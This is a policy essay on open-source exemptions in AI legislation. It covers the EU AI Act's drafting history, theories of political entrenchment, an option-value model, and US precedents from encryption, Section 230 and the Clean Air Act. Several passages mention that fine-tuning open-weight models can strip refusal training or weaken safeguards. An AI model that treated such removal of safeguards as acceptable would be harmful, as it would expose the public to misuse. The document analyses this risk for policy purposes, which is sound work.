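# Open-source exemptions in AI legislation and whether they can be narrowed

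## Open-source exemptions and how legal exemptions become lasting

An open-source exemption frees openly released AI from some or all of the duties that the same law puts on other AI. The best-known example, in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, stops applying once a model falls into the Act's "systemic risk" category. The treatment of open models was also a central dispute over SB 1047, a California safety bill for very large models, which the governor vetoed in the same year. Later state laws and US federal policy also require less of developers who publish their models, often without using the word "exemption".

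Lawmakers who exempt open-source models may later want to withdraw the exemption, for example if models that anyone can download become able to help someone make a biological weapon. They would then face a technical problem, because copies of a published model stay in circulation, and possibly a political one, because some laws become much harder to repeal than they were to pass.

### What publishing a model's weights does

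A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers by training the model on a vast collection of examples. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts. Once the model is trained, anyone who has the weights can copy them for almost nothing.

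Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Many companies instead keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model. In 2024, NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, described what changes when a developer publishes the weights. Users can adapt the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), at a small fraction of the original cost. The developer cannot see what people do with the model and cannot revoke anyone's access. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which lets a hospital keep patient records in-house but also lets a criminal work unobserved.

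People can fine-tune open-weight models to handle languages that commercial developers neglect, or to remove the training that makes the models refuse harmful requests. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards accidentally. However, they add that the largest models need so much computing power and skill to run and modify that the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

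Developers can open a closed model later, but they cannot undo publication, as Tse and colleagues point out. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misusers. But a determined person can still get the file from somebody who kept it. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party who could remove it.

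Narrowing an exemption affects almost only future releases, because every model published under the old rule remains available. NTIA therefore expected restrictions to work best on models not yet widely released.

### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

Politicians and companies often call all of these models "open source", but the term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, issued one for AI in October 2024. As *MusGO* (2025) summarises it, a developer must provide the source code, the weights and sufficient information about the training data, and users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. Meta's Llama models don't meet this definition and are only open-weight, because Meta withholds the training code and attaches restrictive licence conditions.

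An exemption for models released under open-source licences covers fewer models than one for models with downloadable weights, provided that someone enforces the distinction. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) criticises the EU Act for defining "free and open source licences" loosely, which invites "open-washing", where a firm claims the benefits of openness while withholding much of what would make its model open.

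A model's licence has a large effect on the benefits of openness, because it determines who may build on the model, but it has little effect on misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade military use. Under a strict reading of a licence-based test, a company that prohibits weapons work in its licence can lose an open-source exemption, while a company that prohibits nothing keeps it.

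### The forms that favourable treatment takes

An express exemption names open release and removes duties from it. The EU AI Act contains a partial exemption of this kind. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) notes that open developers of general-purpose models keep some of their obligations, and that the exemption does not cover high-risk systems or models with systemic risk.

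A legislature can also exempt open developers less visibly, by defining the regulated party so that they fall outside it or by setting a threshold of size or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) that few open models cross. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a case from ordinary software. A 2025 California law requires operating systems to send apps a user's age range. After open-source developers objected, legislators revised the definition of "operating system provider" to exclude anyone who distributes software under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it.

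A control-based duty applies to open developers but covers only what they know or can still control. For example, a duty to monitor customers would not extend to people who run the model on their own computers. Slater defends this as the right principle for regulation in general and denies that it amounts to an exemption for openness. The principle is largely sensible, since nobody can comply with a duty to switch off a stranger's computer. But the developer chose to give up control, and a rule based only on control after release attaches no consequence to that choice. Duties to test a model before release would fill this gap, because every developer has control at that stage.

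Finally, a government can decline to restrict open models through executive policy. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compared restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the field while keeping the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring in 2024 and advised against restrictions "at this time".

These forms differ in how hard they are to remove. An incoming president can rescind an executive policy on the first day, as President Trump did in January 2025 with his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had commissioned the NTIA study. Removing an express exemption requires legislation, but opponents can point to the clause they want to delete. A definition or a control-based duty may contain no such clause, and opponents would then have to write new obligations for open developers and win a majority for each. That makes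 these two forms perhaps the most durable.

### How a repealable law becomes hard to repeal

A legislature can repeal an exemption by the same procedure it used to pass it. If exemptions last against a majority's wishes, the obstacle to repeal must be political. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call this functional entrenchment, as distinct from the formal kind, in which a constitution requires a supermajority for amendments. Their leading example is Social Security, the US public pension, which has no special legal protection. President Franklin Roosevelt meant to make repeal politically impossible, and on the usual account he succeeded because the programme created a powerful group with a stake in defending it.

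Levinson and Sachs use two baselines to judge whether a law is entrenched. Under the first, a law is entrenched if something prevents a present majority from getting its way, so that the law survives although legislators would not enact it today. The second compares how hard the law is to change now with how hard it was to create. Levinson and Sachs would not call laws against murder entrenched, because those laws last through nearly universal support. They also set aside, for working purposes, cases where people come to like a policy through living with it. On that definition, an exemption that survives because lawmakers have come to favor open models is a result of ordinary democracy rather than entrenchment.

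*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) offers a reason why the difficulty would grow with time. Pierson uses a strict version of "path dependence", in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder. He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If *r* of the first *n* draws were red, the chance that the next one is red is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After a single red draw, that chance is two in three. After a hundred draws, one more ball changes the proportion of red balls by less than a percentage point, and the proportion settles at a level that depends largely on chance in the early draws.

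The urn is a better model of the habits and investments that form around a statute than of the statute itself, which one vote can reverse. Pierson borrows four sources of increasing returns in technology from the economist Brian Arthur: high set-up costs, learning by use, gains from doing what others do, and expectations that become self-fulfilling. He finds all four in politics too, where short electoral horizons make them worse. He also allows that governments can sometimes force a change of path, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system, but he thinks such changes are much less likely when switching is expensive.

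The sociologist Paul Starr's book *Entrenchment* (2019) covers similar ground over several centuries, from inherited land to the welfare state. According to Krammer's review, the book distinguishes deliberate attempts to make a change irreversible, feedback that locks a change in whether or not anyone planned it, and "cultural" entrenchment, in which beliefs and social ties support the arrangement. Starr uses the word neutrally, for the rule of law as well as for privilege. He also told DiMaggio, in *Democracy's Long Game*, that an arrangement may look entrenched only because no determined opponent has yet attacked it.

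### The mechanisms applied to open models

The process starts with investment. A developer compares the cost of compliance for closed and open releases, chooses an open release partly because the law requires less, and builds a business on it. Other firms then build products on the model. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats this as a game in which the producer of a general-purpose model picks a level of openness and specialist firms decide how to adapt the model, so a change in the rules alters both choices. The paper finds that the predicted outcomes match real release strategies, which supports the first step, that developers respond to openness rules.

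There is less evidence of actual reliance. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of how publishers on Hugging Face refer to the EU Act, suggests that some may say nothing about compliance because they think they are exempt. Many of them may be wrong, since the exemption requires published information about the model, and earlier research found that fewer than half of the models on the site have even a model card, the standard description page. Their mistake could still matter politically, because publishers who wrongly believe they are exempt will see ordinary enforcement as the withdrawal of their exemption.

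Still, the comparison with pensions is weak in one respect. A pensioner loses income when the government cuts the programme, but when lawmakers narrow an exemption, a firm that has already downloaded a model keeps it and the permission to use it. The firm loses only access to future models. That is a real loss because models age within months, but existing products keep running.

Once people have invested, they have a reason to organise. Pierson points out that laws are public goods for those who benefit from them, so each beneficiary is tempted to let others do the lobbying. Small groups with large stakes overcome this more easily than the general public, which would gain from a narrower exemption a lower chance of a disaster that has not happened. In summer 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter in favour of open-weight AI. Slater reports that the letter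 asked for targeted measures against genuine risks instead of sweeping restrictions.

This impressive coalition does not fit the Social Security pattern exactly. Open-source software had defenders decades before any AI exemption existed, so the exemptions did not create them. Slater complains that open developers lack the legal and technical staff to follow all the bills that affect them. The other side is not wholly diffuse either, because companies that sell access to closed models have a commercial interest in burdens on free competitors, whether or not they act on it.

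Several institutions can also block a change to an exemption. An amendment to the EU Act needs a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both Parliament and Council. A US federal statute must pass two chambers and escape a veto. These hurdles were just as high when legislators adopted the exemption, so on Levinson and Sachs's second baseline they do not by themselves prove entrenchment, but they do protect whichever rule was adopted first. Politicians' short time horizons add to this protection. Pierson recalls that David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on Social Security's deficit because it would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Similarly, a politician who narrows an exemption angers developers immediately and gets no credit if the change prevents an attack.

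Copying between legislatures strengthens these effects. A legislator who needs a definition of open-source software can take one from another state's law, and each adoption makes the next more attractive because companies prefer to comply with one definition. Colorado, for instance, took a similar approach to California's in its age-verification law. Copying can also spread defects. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* notes that a US proposal, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, contemplated an exemption for "open source foundation models" without defining open source. Critics find a similar fault in the EU text.

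An exemption can also come to cover more dangerous models without any lobbying. *Why Politicians Have Incentives to Let Outdated Policies Linger* (Waikar, 2017) describes "policy decay", in which events make a law outdated and the law is hard to correct. If an exemption's text stays the same while open models improve, it covers increasingly capable models.

Marginal risk, the usual test for restricting open models, may make exemptions even harder to correct. It is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so a model slightly more dangerous than its predecessor adds only a slight risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of such increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a substantial increase.

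### Four signs of entrenchment, and what would count against it

If these mechanisms are at work, the later history of the exemptions should show it in four ways:

1. **The exemption survives attempts to narrow it.** Survival only counts where somebody with real support tried, for the reason Starr gives. It counts most when evidence of danger has grown in the meantime.
2. **It widens.** Lawmakers extend it to more models or lift more duties. Growth in what exempt models can do is policy decay, and a separate matter.
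3. **Other legislatures copy it**, preferably in wording close enough to rule out coincidence.
4. **Its opponents stop asking for its removal.** This one is easy to misread. Opponents who have changed their minds show that persuasion worked. Opponents who still think the exemption dangerous, but now ask only for small adjustments to it, show that they have given up.

The clearest evidence against entrenchment would be a legislature that narrowed an exemption without unusual political difficulty, and developers who complied despite objecting. A built-in limit that regulators enforce would also count against it, as would new laws that treat open and closed models alike. If most legislators would vote for the same exemption again today, knowing what they now know, it is popular rather than entrenched.

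Saint-Paul (2022), in *Book Review*, takes from Starr the idea that entrenched arrangements build up tension with changed circumstances until a crisis breaks out. An exemption might survive every attempt at modest amendment for ten years and then be repealed within weeks of a serious attack. It would be hard to classify, because it would have been entrenched until the attack. The repeal would also come too late to affect the model the attackers used.

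### The option-value argument, in both directions

Policymakers have to decide before the evidence is complete, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Economists have a standard tool for such decisions called option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model brings a benefit *b* in the first year and *B* in all later years. With probability *p* the model turns out to be dangerous, and its release then causes a loss *L*. Immediate release is worth *b* + *B* − *pL* on average. Waiting a year gives up *b*, but if the year reveals which models are dangerous, the safe ones can still come out, which is worth (1 − *p*)*B*. Waiting is the better choice when

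*p*(*L* − *B*) > *b*.

A large enough loss satisfies this condition even when the danger is unlikely. This argument for keeping the power to restrict open models depends on the fact that nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

But restrictions can become entrenched as well. A licensing regime would create an agency with a mission and incumbents who had already paid for their licences, and the veto points that protect an exemption would protect the regime equally. Let *q* be the chance that a restriction stays in force although the model proved safe. Waiting is now better only when

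*p*(*L* − *B*) > *b* + *q*(1 − *p*)*B*.

If *b* = 1, *B* = 10 and the chance of danger is one per cent, waiting is better once the potential loss exceeds 110, provided restrictions always end when they should. If there is an even chance that they stay in place, the loss must exceed 605. The figures are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on whether a government can be trusted to lift a restriction. Important benefits are also at stake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that some models might enable acute misuse if open, and that others might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power if closed.

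Releasing a model is harder to reverse than restricting one. A bad restriction does damage every year it lasts, but a later legislature can repeal it with effort, whereas no legislature can stop a released file from circulating. However, the calculation assumes that a year of waiting produces useful evidence. NTIA noted that most research uses models that are already out, so the evidence for a restriction may arrive only after the release that the restriction should have prevented. Özcan and her co-authors conclude that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a costly mistake. Developers can get some of this evidence before release by fine-tuning a model for harmful purposes and measuring what it can then do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* considers this test necessary for worst-case assessment.

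A government can also keep the power to restrict open-weight models without using it. NTIA took this position in 2024, favoring no restrictions for now but a standing capacity to act. On the reasoning above, that is a sensible place to start, but it requires officials to act quickly. Advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, so officials have only that long to see what a new capability does in closed products before anyone can download it. Legislatures seldom amend a statute in that time. Unless some authority already has the legal power to act and the staff to notice when it should, it will usually be too late to restrict the capability.

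## Earlier exemptions that lawmakers tried to narrow, 1970 to 2021

Three older disputes in US law show what happens when the government tries to regulate something that it has exempted, or that people think it should exempt. They concern published encryption software, the immunity of online platforms for what their users post, and old power plants under the Clean Air Act. The cases show which obstacles mattered when somebody tried to narrow an exemption. They cannot show how often narrowing succeeds, because all three are well-documented disputes, and exemptions that legislators repealed without a fight leave few records.

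### Encryption source code under the export rules

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. In the early 1990s the US State Department classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, because officials feared that foreign targets would use it to hide their communications from US intelligence. The Commerce Department took over licensing of non-military encryption exports in December 1996. Its export rules already exempted software that was publicly available or came from fundamental research, but it did not apply either exemption to encryption software. It also treated posting encryption software online as an export unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. Exporting encryption code on a floppy disk required a licence even if the same code could generally be exported in a printed book without one.

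Academic cryptographers had the most immediate reason to object, because they use source code, the human-readable text of a program, to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues test them. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department said he needed a licence even for the academic paper describing it, and dropped that position only after he sued in February 1995. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* traces the eight years of litigation that followed. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She later ruled that the State Department's licensing rules, and then the Commerce Department's, were an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a restriction imposed before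 publication.

On 6 May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, on narrow grounds. Judge Betty Fletcher held that the licensing system was a prior restraint because it applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. Officials could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Fletcher stressed that much software is not expressive. Her reasoning left open whether a licensing scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and judicial review would have passed. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that encryption code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. He would have let Bernstein argue only that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work.

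The government asked for a rehearing in June 1999, and on 30 September the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion, which therefore binds no one. The rehearing never took place, because the government first changed the rules and the court sent the case back to Judge Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but he lost in 2003 for lack of standing, after a government lawyer assured the court that officials would not enforce several provisions. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) points out that Patel never decided whether the new rules were constitutional.

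Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. A district court ruled that source code was too functional to deserve First Amendment protection. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* on 4 April 2000 and held that the First Amendment does protect source code. But it added that a court should consider what the code can do when it weighs the government's reasons for regulating, and that national security can outweigh the interest in speech. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would directly reduce them. The Sixth Circuit did not strike down any regulation, and it sent the case back to the district court to be reconsidered under the amended rules.

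The two cases therefore protect publishers much less than the phrase "code is speech" suggests. *Junger* still stands as an appeals court ruling, but it lets the government regulate code if it can justify doing so. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech at all.

The executive branch gave publishers their exemption. The White House announced a new encryption policy on 16 September 1999, while the government's request for a rehearing was pending, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on 14 January 2000. Anyone could publish encryption source code without review if they emailed the bureau, a part of the Commerce Department, a copy or the web address. The main condition was that the publisher did not demand royalties on products built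 with the code, though a separate provision gave similar treatment to publicly available code that carried such royalties. The bureau said it had partly taken account of the "open source" approach to software development. Publishers did not have to screen downloads, and posting code where anyone could fetch it did not count as knowingly making a prohibited export. This is close to the control-based duty in some AI laws, because publishers were responsible for posting the code and hardly at all for what strangers did with it afterwards.

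Bernstein's victories in court gave the government a reason to settle the matter, but commercial pressure could have produced the same rule. Companies feared that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members and other approved countries, and the bureau promised not to leave US exporters at a disadvantage. IBM, Microsoft, Sun Microsystems and Citigroup were among the companies that sent the bureau comments. Academics who wanted to publish code therefore had the support of large firms, at least for looser controls in general.

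The exemption then widened twice more. In January 2011, *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software*, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), removed certain publicly available programs in object code, the machine-readable form, from the export rules. In March 2021, BIS dropped the email notice for published source code that uses standard cryptography, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's note *BIS eliminates most reporting requirements for open source and mass market encryption*. Most published encryption code, which had required a licence about 25 years earlier, now required neither a licence nor a notice. Publishers of "non-standard" cryptography, which generally means proprietary or unpublished methods, still had to notify the government.

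The widening of an exemption is one sign of entrenchment, but it is weak evidence here because officials who simply thought the controls were pointless would also have widened the exemption. The history is better evidence about the opposite worry, that restrictions on publication become permanent. The licensing of published encryption code ended less than five years after Bernstein sued, without the need for a statute. A licensing rule for open-weight models might be just as reversible if the executive could lift it alone and large companies wanted it gone.

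### Online platforms and Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects websites from most civil and state-law liability for what their users post. Social networks, marketplaces and discussion forums rely on it. It has never blocked federal criminal prosecution.

Congress narrowed this immunity in 2018 because of sex trafficking, and mainly because of the classified-advertising site Backpage. Craigslist, a rival site, had closed its "adult" section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Buyers and sellers of commercial sex then moved to Backpage, which became the market leader. Large majorities in both chambers passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which became law on 11 April 2018. The Act made it a federal crime to run an online platform with the intent to promote or facilitate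 prostitution, with a maximum of 25 years in prison for aggravated cases, and let victims in those cases sue. It also removed Section 230 immunity for certain trafficking and prostitution claims.

Under the theory of entrenchment, this should have been difficult, because Section 230 was 22 years old and some of the richest companies in the world benefited from it. Two things probably made it easier. The harm had identifiable victims and a well-known company to blame, so voting against the bill was politically risky. The exception also covered only one subject, so most platforms could keep nearly all of their immunity. Congress therefore did not have to defeat the whole coalition behind Section 230, and few in that coalition wanted to publicly defend the part being removed.

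The new law was hardly used in its first three years. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that federal prosecutors had brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled such platforms between 2014 and 2020, mostly under older racketeering and money-laundering statutes. By March 2021 they had brought one case under FOSTA's provision on aggravated violations, against the owner of a site called CityXGuide, and had not sought restitution for victims. A court had dismissed the only civil claim the auditors found. In an earlier case under the basic offence, the judge acquitted the defendant of that charge before it reached the jury. Justice Department officials told the auditors that the law was new, did not apply to conduct before April 2018, and added little to charges that already worked.

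Federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law, so they did not need the new statute to shut down the company that had prompted it. GAO acknowledges that the effects of the two events cannot be separated because they happened so close together. Together they drove many platforms overseas and scattered the market among smaller sites. According to a 2019 FBI document, agents had become significantly worse at finding victims and traffickers after the seizure. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, while requests to foreign countries could take months or years.

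Critics took the audit as proof that the law had failed, and Fight for the Future's *New GAO Report confirms* (2021) called the law a disaster. The GAO official responsible for the report told the magazine Filter that such a conclusion "may be premature" after three years, although she agreed that FOSTA had not produced a wave of prosecutions. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* adds that, according to several studies, the law probably put sex workers in more danger by closing the sites where they advertised and shared information. It also found little interest in Congress in reviewing the law, even after the audit. Legislators had narrowed a popular immunity and left the change in place with very little evidence that it worked. If that is typical, restrictions passed after a shocking event may be harder to revisit than the encryption rules were.

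### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

Coal-fired power plants emit sulphur dioxide, which damages the lungs and causes acid rain. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set emission limits for new plants and left existing plants largely to the states. Amendments in 1977 made the federal rules for new plants much stricter through a permit process called New Source Review. A large new boiler had to remove up to 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide that its coal would otherwise produce. In practice, this meant installing a "scrubber" to clean the exhaust gas. For a modest boiler of 100 megawatts, a scrubber cost between $25 million and $150 million. Existing boilers were exempt from these requirements unless their owners substantially modified them. This exemption is known as grandfathering.

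*Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues, 2016) describes the exemption as the result of political compromise. Legislators could accept it because they expected it to expire by itself. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) reports that people then put the economic life of a coal plant at about 30 years, and that Senator Howard Baker expected most plants over 20 years old to close within the next 5 to 20 years. But more than 40 per cent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018.

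The exemption itself helped to keep old plants open. By making new plants expensive, the law raised the value of every old plant that could sell the same electricity without a scrubber. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same study, compared exempt boilers with regulated ones. It found that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, and added about 1,150 hours of operation a year. Those figures imply that the yearly chance of retirement fell from about 4 per cent to 1.6 per cent. If both rates stayed constant, 72 of every 100 boilers would still be running after 20 years with the exemption, compared with 44 without it.

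The study estimates that the extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year, and describes that figure as conservative. The figure is less certain than the finding on retirement, because the 2022 version also found that exempt boilers ran longer and closed later, but put the damage at $65 billion for 1998 alone.

The Environmental Protection Agency had also assumed that the exempt boilers would disappear, in its case within 15 to 25 years. Owners kept repairing them instead, and under President Clinton the agency sued, arguing that much of this work went beyond "routine maintenance" and so ended the exemption. Power Magazine, a trade publication, complains that the alleged violations look like ordinary repairs, such as new fans and boiler tubing. An exemption that ends upon modification gives owners a reason to avoid improvements or to describe them as something else.

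In 1990 Congress regulated the old plants without changing New Source Review. It created the Acid Rain Program, which required power plants to hold a tradable permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. The programme covered the largest boilers first and later nearly all of them, whatever their age. Existing plants received some permits free, in amounts based on the fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987, and their owners kept receiving them even after closing a plant. Bialek and colleagues think that the free permits therefore gave owners no reason to keep old boilers running. This may be the most useful precedent for narrowing an exemption, because legislators left the exempting clause unchanged, imposed a new duty on old and new plants alike, and compensated owners without rewarding them for keeping old plants open.

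It was only a partial success. Permit prices fell as low as one cent a ton in some years, and the 2025 study found that the exemption still had strong effects long after Congress and regulators had added stricter rules. The 2022 version found a weaker effect in states with their own strict sulphur rules.

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

None of these cases involved something that might help someone kill large numbers of people and that officials could not recall. Published encryption code could not be recalled, but the government mainly risked losing intelligence, and the same code protected ordinary people's credit card numbers. Coal plants harmed public health on a large scale, but gradually, and a regulator can order a plant to close. Federal agents could seize Backpage. All three cases come from the United States, so they are weak evidence of how EU institutions would behave.

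Strict duties on new open-weight releases could make the models already in circulation more attractive and keep them in use longer, as strict rules for new power plants did with old boilers. The effect should be smaller for AI, because an old model soon falls behind its successors, while a boiler from 1970 produces the same electricity as a new one.

A more serious difference is that open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, while the earlier rules took years to change. Backpage had led its market for more than seven years when FOSTA passed, and Congress took 13 years after the 1977 amendments to put a price on the old plants' emissions. Even the encryption rules, which the executive could change by itself, took almost five years of litigation to loosen.

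## How the EU AI Act came to exempt open-source AI, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no exemption for open-source AI. It regulated AI systems according to their purpose. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, would count as "high-risk", and the company selling it would have to meet requirements on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Language models with no particular purpose did not fit this scheme well. The employers' federation BusinessEurope later pointed out that the Commission's proposal had not included general-purpose AI.

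The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, had to agree on the Act. Each adopted its own version of the draft, and they then negotiated a final text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. By June 2023 both versions covered general-purpose AI, so the two institutions had to decide what to require of developers who give such AI away.

### Open source in the drafts of 2022 and 2023

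At first, the drafters mentioned open source only to make sure that the Act covered it. In May 2022, under the French presidency, a draft by the Council of the EU (2022) defined a general-purpose AI system as one that performs widely applicable functions, such as recognising images or answering questions. The definition applied however the provider brought the system to market, "including as open source software". If a company built such a system into a high-risk product, the system's provider would have to help that company comply with the Act.

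The Council kept this general approach in the position it adopted in December 2022. BusinessEurope complained that the effect on open source was unknown and asked for an impact assessment. Creative Commons (2022), a non-profit that publishes free copyright licences, argued in *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* for more tailored rules on sharing open-source tools, because the same tool can end up in many different products.

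Parliament wrote duties for "foundation models", the large models underneath products such as ChatGPT, that would apply even before anyone had built a product on them. Its position passed on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Article 2(5e) of that position would expressly exempt AI "components" under free and open-source licences, unless a provider marketed them as part of a high-risk system or of a system subject to the Act's bans or transparency rules. But the article's last sentence excluded foundation models from the exemption. Open Future's *Joint IMCO LIBE report adopted in committee* concluded that open general-purpose models would have to meet the same obligations as all other general-purpose models.

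Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* found the text ambiguous about whether open-source foundation models were exempt. Article 28b imposed the duties on foundation models whatever their licence. But Recital 12b, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, suggested that the Act would not cover developers who merely posted open-source components in a public repository. The ambiguity was probably smaller than it looked, because a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Open Future also thought the duties too vague to comply with, and counted the word "appropriate" six times in Article 28b.

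Reactions to Parliament's text depended on what people published. The Free Software Foundation Europe, in *EU* (2023), celebrated a far-reaching exemption for non-profit organisations and small software projects. Organisations that trained or hosted large models saw the text as a threat.

### Who asked for what

On 26 July 2023, the code-hosting site GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, the research group EleutherAI, the German data association LAION and the think tank Open Future published a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (listed on EleutherAI's site as *Supporting OS in the AIAct*). Its five requests included a clear definition of "AI components" and confirmation that people do not take on duties under the Act by developing such components together and posting them in public repositories. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*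 explained the concern that the Act might treat an early-stage open project as a finished commercial product.

These organisations wanted lighter duties but did not ask lawmakers to leave large models unregulated. The think tank Open Future accepted the need for safeguards on foundation models in its announcement *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023). The image-model company Stability AI took a similar position in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*. It argued that a large company with a compliance department might manage the proposed obligations, but that the independent researchers who share thousands of open models could not.

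Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, argued that the Act should regulate products that use AI, not the models themselves. It had good access to the French government through its adviser Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had both criticised the EU's proposals (Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo, Reuters). By autumn 2023 negotiators were converging on stricter rules for more powerful models. Then Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from their own AI companies, turned against binding rules for foundation models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The firm thought the reversal could jeopardise the entire Act.

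The three governments set out their position in a joint paper in November. They proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first, which the paper called "mandatory self-regulation" (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models*, 2023). Developers would publish data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*. As reported, the proposal covered every foundation model, open or closed. It alarmed many AI experts, some of whom warned the German government on 28 November that an Act without foundation models would be a historic failure.

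### The last two weeks of negotiation

Spain, which then chaired the Council, sent governments a compromise on the same day. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added more for models with "systemic risk". Developers could use codes of practice to show that they complied. A model would presumably pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The user count would have suited closed models better, since people can download an open model without registering.

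The draft duties made no distinction between open and closed models, but in an accompanying question Spain asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk and for open-source systems that were not high-risk. The note was about how far governments could move towards Parliament's position, so the request may well have come from Parliament. In a forum discussion, *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, a former EU employee who later joined the Open Source Initiative claims responsibility for creating the exemption and adds that nobody at the time knew what "open source AI" meant. The Initiative did not publish its definition until after the Act had entered into force.

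Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reports that by 7 December negotiators had a provisional deal that left most open-source models outside the obligations. The threshold for systemic risk had also dropped to 10^25 operations, from 10^26 nine days earlier. Nothing published shows that negotiators traded the lower threshold for the exemption, but it meant that open models would lose the exemption with far less computation than under the November figure.

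In *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI*, Castro (2024) reports that the treatment of open source remained in dispute until the final hours before the political agreement on 8 December. Policymakers worried about it because many of Europe's more successful AI start-ups had released open models.

Mistral and the three governments probably made negotiators more willing to compromise, but the result looks more like what the six organisations had requested. Binding duties for models survived, with fewer for open developers below the top tier. Mistral then gave critics an argument against the exemption. In February 2024, shortly before Parliament's final vote, it announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its most capable model, Mistral Large, as a closed product, which the exemption does not cover.

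From its first appearance in the Council's papers, the exemption for general-purpose models did not cover models with systemic risk. This also weakens the idea that open developers were promised a permanent exemption, and a company that read the Act in 2024 and expected its most powerful open models to stay exempt had misread it.

### The case for no exemption

Parliament had good reasons for excluding foundation models from its open-source exemption. A model can do the same damage under any licence. Nobody can recall published weights, so an exemption removes legal duties from the releases whose mistakes are hardest to correct.

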